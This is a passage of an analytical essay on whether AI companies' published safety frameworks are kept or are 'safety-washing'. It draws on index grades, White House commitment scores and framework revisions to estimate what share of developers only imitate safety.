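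Investors did not punish caution either. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had pushed back the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. But rumours had circulated that weekend of a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, so the rise may have had nothing to do with the delay. The delay also shows that a company can hold back a model without a binding promise to do so.

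Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months and that Jacob Coxon, an employee, had resigned over safety. Coxon spoke at a protest of more than 100 people outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Their main complaint was that Anthropic was bringing the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. The weakened pledge may also have contributed to these departures, but it is unclear how much. No published figures appear to show that a significant number of customers left because of the revision.

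The best evidence that anyone remembered the pledge is *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published the day before the share sale. It accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" after it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, led the statement, and more than 1,000 people signed it, including winners of the Nobel Prize and the Turing Award. "Quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic had announced the new policy and explained it at length, but the signatories still held the change against the company nine months later.

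The statement condemns only Anthropic, although by the institute's account Google DeepMind and Meta had abandoned their pledges more completely than Anthropic had. The organisers explain that Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and uses that reputation to advance its ambitions. BP attracted more criticism than Exxon in Johannesburg for a similar reason. If critics choose their targets this way, a developer that publishes a framework and otherwise says little about safety can drop its promises at less risk than one that has built its reputation on them.

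Among people who follow AI closely, some of the distrust did spread. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many of them thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some said no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not. The institute's reviewers likewise said that the companies' retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Birds similarly stop avoiding a warning pattern after eating too many harmless butterflies that carry it. But these readers already studied the frameworks and had doubts about some of them. A buyer who never knew that Anthropic had promised to pause has no reason to trust the next developer's framework less.

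## What is known about AI developers

Whether readers are right to distrust every framework because one company retreated depends on what share of the others are empty. Nobody appears to have measured that share. Published frameworks are fairly easy to count, but evidence about how many are empty is patchy and comes mostly from studies designed to measure something else.

### Counting frameworks

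Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) counted at least twelve companies with safety frameworks in a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, more than twice the number at the start of that year. Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of these documents in *Silent Revision* and still counted twelve developers in September 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind, Naver and Magic followed in 2024. The other seven (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI) published theirs between 3 and 17 February 2025, though xAI's was a draft.

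Eight of the twenty companies that pledged to publish a framework are missing from this list. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two are borderline. IBM summarised its existing AI governance but published no framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had kept the pledge. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed it.

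Even this count is becoming less clear, and the total is now twelve or thirteen. In November 2026 Zhipu, now called Z.ai, co-wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety. The framework offers guidelines for any developer that lets others download its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. It is debatable whether guidelines for a whole group of developers count as Z.ai's own promise.

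### The Summer 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2026 is the broadest recent assessment of what developers do. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. One area covers published safety frameworks, and another, risk assessment, covers "implemented assessments, not stated commitments". The risk assessment indicators include tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing before release and rewards for people who report flaws.

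| Company | Published its own framework by June 2026 | Grade for safety frameworks | Grade for risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C+ |
| Meta | Yes | C− | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | D | D− |
| Z.ai | No | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F |
| Mistral | No | F | F |

Each of the five companies with a framework got a better grade for risk assessment than any of the four without one. For each of the five, the framework grade and the risk assessment grade are within one step of each other, whereas a developer that wrote an impressive framework and then ignored it should have a high grade for the first and a low grade for the second. Judging by these grades, outsiders could learn something about a developer's practice from its published framework.

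However, the two columns are not independent. The institute relies mainly on what companies publish, plus a survey, and says it has to assume their official reports are truthful. A company that is good at producing documents could therefore do well on both, so this method would miss a convincing imitator.

The index also concludes that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". The institute based this on a comparison of reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI with their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. A company can lobby against a safety law while fully following its own framework, so the finding does not show that frameworks are empty. It is evidence of safety-washing in the broad sense, but is little help in estimating the washing share.

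The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported in its previous edition that reviewers saw a "persistent gap" between published frameworks and actual practice. Its examples were the lack of basics such as independent oversight and measurable thresholds. Lacking independent oversight breaks a company's commitments only if the company had promised it.

Mistral, which came last, objected to the index's whole approach. It told Axios that the index penalises open-source developers like itself, whose business users can build the safety controls they need into the models they download. It added that models open to independent scrutiny are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe.

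Mistral has a point about scrutiny, because anyone with the weights can test the model without the developer's permission, which makes checking easier. But its answer concerns what happens after release, and much of the risk-assessment grade concerns testing before release. Tse and colleagues, who favour open models, argue that developers of such models need more cautious thresholds before release, because nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded.

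The institute has long campaigned against extreme AI risks, and several reviewers hold similar views, so the panel may grade every company harshly. The order of the companies could still be right, but fewer would reach any particular grade. Missing information may also lower some grades. Only five of the nine companies, not including xAI, answered the institute's survey.

### One set of grades, several washing shares

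Calculating a washing share from the index requires choosing which risk-assessment grade counts as practising safety. The table shows this calculation for the five companies with frameworks.

| Lowest grade that counts as practising | Companies that fall short | Washing share |
|---|---|---|
| D− (any pass) | None | 0% |
| D | xAI | 20% |
| C | Meta and xAI | 40% |
| B | All five | 100% |

The 40% matches the ceiling in several earlier examples only by coincidence, since those examples used invented values.

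The strong version of the conjecture, that imitators stay a minority, holds easily if the pass mark is a C and fails completely if it is a B. The companies and their grades are the same in both rows. A researcher who chose the pass mark after seeing the grades could support either conclusion, so a fair test would have to set it beforehand.

The letter grades don't show which companies only imitate safety, because the reviewers judged companies against an absolute standard, not against their own promises. A company that promises little and does little could keep every promise and get a D−, while one that promises a great deal could break several promises and get a C+.

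If a company counted as an imitator whenever its risk assessment grade was lower than its framework grade, the washing share would be 60%, because Anthropic, Meta and xAI each did one step worse on risk assessment. Oddly, this would count Anthropic as an imitator even though it has the best framework grade and shares the top grade for risk assessment. Not every reviewer graded every area, so a one-step difference may only mean that some reviewers were stricter than others.

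A reliable estimate of the share of frameworks that are empty would test only part of the conjecture. If most frameworks were empty and stayed that way without losing outsiders' trust, the strong version would be wrong. But a share of 40% would not show that there is a ceiling on imitation. To show that, researchers would have to observe outsiders challenging frameworks more as the share rose, and imitators giving up as a result.

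### Promises to the White House

A better method is to start from what companies promised. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They studied eight voluntary commitments that fifteen companies made to the US government in 2023 and that Apple joined in 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company tests its models with outside experts. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it met. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, and agreed on 76% before discussing the rest.

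OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple lowest, with 13%. The average was about 53%. Scores also varied greatly between commitments:

- Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-made audio and images. Half of them made no such models and so had little to do, but the other half still averaged 84%.
- They averaged 34% on encouraging outsiders to report flaws.
- They averaged 17% on protecting model weights from theft, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that is impossible if, as it says, eleven companies scored zero and none met all three indicators.

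All sixteen companies published information about what their models can do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared safety information privately with the government.

This pattern is roughly what the mimicry argument would predict, because companies did worst on a promise that is expensive to keep and hard for outsiders to check. But a careful company also has good reason not to describe its security in public. A score of zero means that the researchers found no evidence, so the company could have weak security or could have strong security that it doesn't disclose. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them.

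The researchers also scored generously by giving credit for constructive steps even when a company did something contradictory. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

Later research on safety frameworks has mostly rated the documents themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all twelve on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so an impossible standard is not the only reason for the low scores. The table shows these scores alongside those for the White House commitments, ordered by when each developer first published a framework.

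| Developer | First framework | Quality of framework, 2025 | White House commitments, to end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 33% | 83% |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 20% | 77% (Google) |
| Naver | June 2024 | 10% | Did not sign |
| Magic | July 2024 | 11% | Did not sign |
| Meta | February 2025 | 21% | 67% |
| G42 | February 2025 | 24% | Did not sign |
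| Microsoft | February 2025 | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon | February 2025 | 18% | 67% |
| xAI | February 2025 | 16% | Did not sign |
| Cohere | February 2025 | 8% | 43% |
| Nvidia | February 2025 | 16% | 50% |

SaferAI, the nonprofit that rated the frameworks, helped write G42's, which came third. Its researchers disclose this, and also warn that the ratings may give a high score to a company that writes detailed commitments and doesn't follow them. As an example of a broken promise, they cite xAI, which promised in its framework to share test results but released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

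### Degrees, small numbers and silence

The Grok 4 case is direct evidence that xAI's practice did not match its promise, but it does not settle whether the company's whole framework is empty. If a single breach makes a developer an imitator, xAI is one, but so is Anthropic, which once finished a round of tests three days late. A stricter definition would count only developers whose frameworks have no effect on their decisions, and xAI may be the only candidate among the five developers in the index. The index's reviewers found no procedure connecting xAI's thresholds to release decisions and called the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

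Counting promises instead of developers would avoid this all-or-nothing choice. Zhu identified 73 separate commitments in Anthropic's first framework and 41 in OpenAI's. If each of the twelve frameworks contained 40 promises, there would be 480 to check, and the washing share could be the fraction that developers broke. The ceiling would then apply to the chance that a particular promise is false. But unless someone weighted the promises, finishing a test three days late would count as much as releasing a dangerous model. Outsiders also cannot check most of the promises.

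It would at least reduce a second problem, which is that there are so few developers. Reclassifying one of the five in the index changes the share of imitators by 20 percentage points. If each developer independently had a 40% chance of being an imitator, imitators would still form a majority about 32% of the time among five developers and about 16% of the time among twelve. A majority of imitators in one small industry would therefore be weak evidence against a general tendency for them to stay a minority.

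Another difficulty is that the washing share leaves out developers that publish no framework. If the pass mark for risk assessment is a C, two of the five companies with frameworks (40%) fall short, but so do all four without one, which brings the share to six of nine (67%). The higher figure is more relevant to how safe the industry is, but the mimicry argument concerns only the companies with frameworks.

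A company can also change groups by publishing a document. If the new open-weight framework counts as Z.ai's, and Z.ai's F for risk assessment still applies, three of the six companies with frameworks now fall short. The washing share then rises from 40% to 50%, just enough to contradict the strong version, without any company changing how it tests its models.

California's law will also lead some companies to start publishing safety frameworks. A company must publish one if it exceeds the revenue limit and has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). A company that newly meets both conditions may publish a framework only because the law requires it.

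### Whether the share changed after 2023

The conjecture is mainly that the washing share should rise while outsiders are trusting, then level off. No one has graded developers' practice consistently since 2023, but the 2026 grades give a rough idea of what is possible. The next table assumes that each company's practice has always deserved its 2026 grade for risk assessment, and that a C counts as practising.

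| Date | Published frameworks | C or better | Below C | Not graded | Possible washing share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| End of 2024 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0% to 40% |
| Since February 2025 | 12 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 17% to 75% |

Under these assumptions, the share must have risen from zero, but most of the rise could have come in either 2024 or 2025. The share could now be well below or well above one half. The seven companies the index did not grade are the largest source of uncertainty, and several of them, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, are well known.

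Of the seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023, all but Inflection scored more than half the points for evidence of keeping them. Seven of the eight that signed that September fell short of that standard, as did Apple, which brought the share that fell short to 56% of all sixteen signatories. The later signatories therefore showed less evidence of keeping their promises, as would be expected if imitators join once a promise has gained some prestige.

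More ordinary explanations could also account for the difference between early and late signatories. The researchers suggest that the commitments suited the first group's businesses better, and some of the later companies hardly develop models of their own. The first group also included some of the largest AI companies, which have the resources to document what they do. All the scores use evidence up to the end of 2024, so they compare the two groups at a single point in time and do not show whether any company's conduct changed.

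Among the five companies with frameworks, Meta and xAI had overall grades below C in both the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions of the institute's index, so the share below C was 40% each time. This is weak evidence that the share is stable, because the editions are only half a year apart and the institute added two indicators and a reviewer between them. Overall grades also cover much more than whether a company follows its framework. The grade boundaries are unclear too, since the summer report gives OpenAI, which scored 2.28, an overall grade of C in its table and C+ in its text.

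The number of developers with safety frameworks has hardly changed since February 2025, by which time most of the companies that had pledged to publish one had done so. This might mean that imitation no longer benefits developers, but the number would also have levelled off if companies had always planned to publish by a certain date, even if they had no audience to impress.

The promises have changed more than the number of companies making them. Zhu compared successive versions of frameworks from seven developers. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened or removed the commitment or moved it to another document, but the new versions also added 173 commitments. Where a developer published an account of its changes, readers could not fully identify 64% of the significant ones from it. Language models did much of the coding, and no second person coded the changes independently,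 so the exact percentages are less certain than the direction.

Some changes to frameworks had no new version number. Meta, for instance, replaced its 2025 framework with an edited file under the same label. The edited file no longer covered models that only matched the most capable ones available. Someone checking Meta against the earlier file could therefore find a breach that would not count as one under the later file.

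This makes a falling washing share ambiguous, because developers may have dropped promises that they weren't keeping. For example, xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests in July 2025 exceeded them. The final version, published that August, left the thresholds out. A researcher using the final text would have one fewer possible breach to record.

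The weak version predicts that if developers that practise safety stopped publishing frameworks, some imitators would lose their protection and stop publishing them too, an effect that would be easier to recognise. This has not been properly tested, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the three companies with the best grades for risk assessment, all still publish their frameworks.
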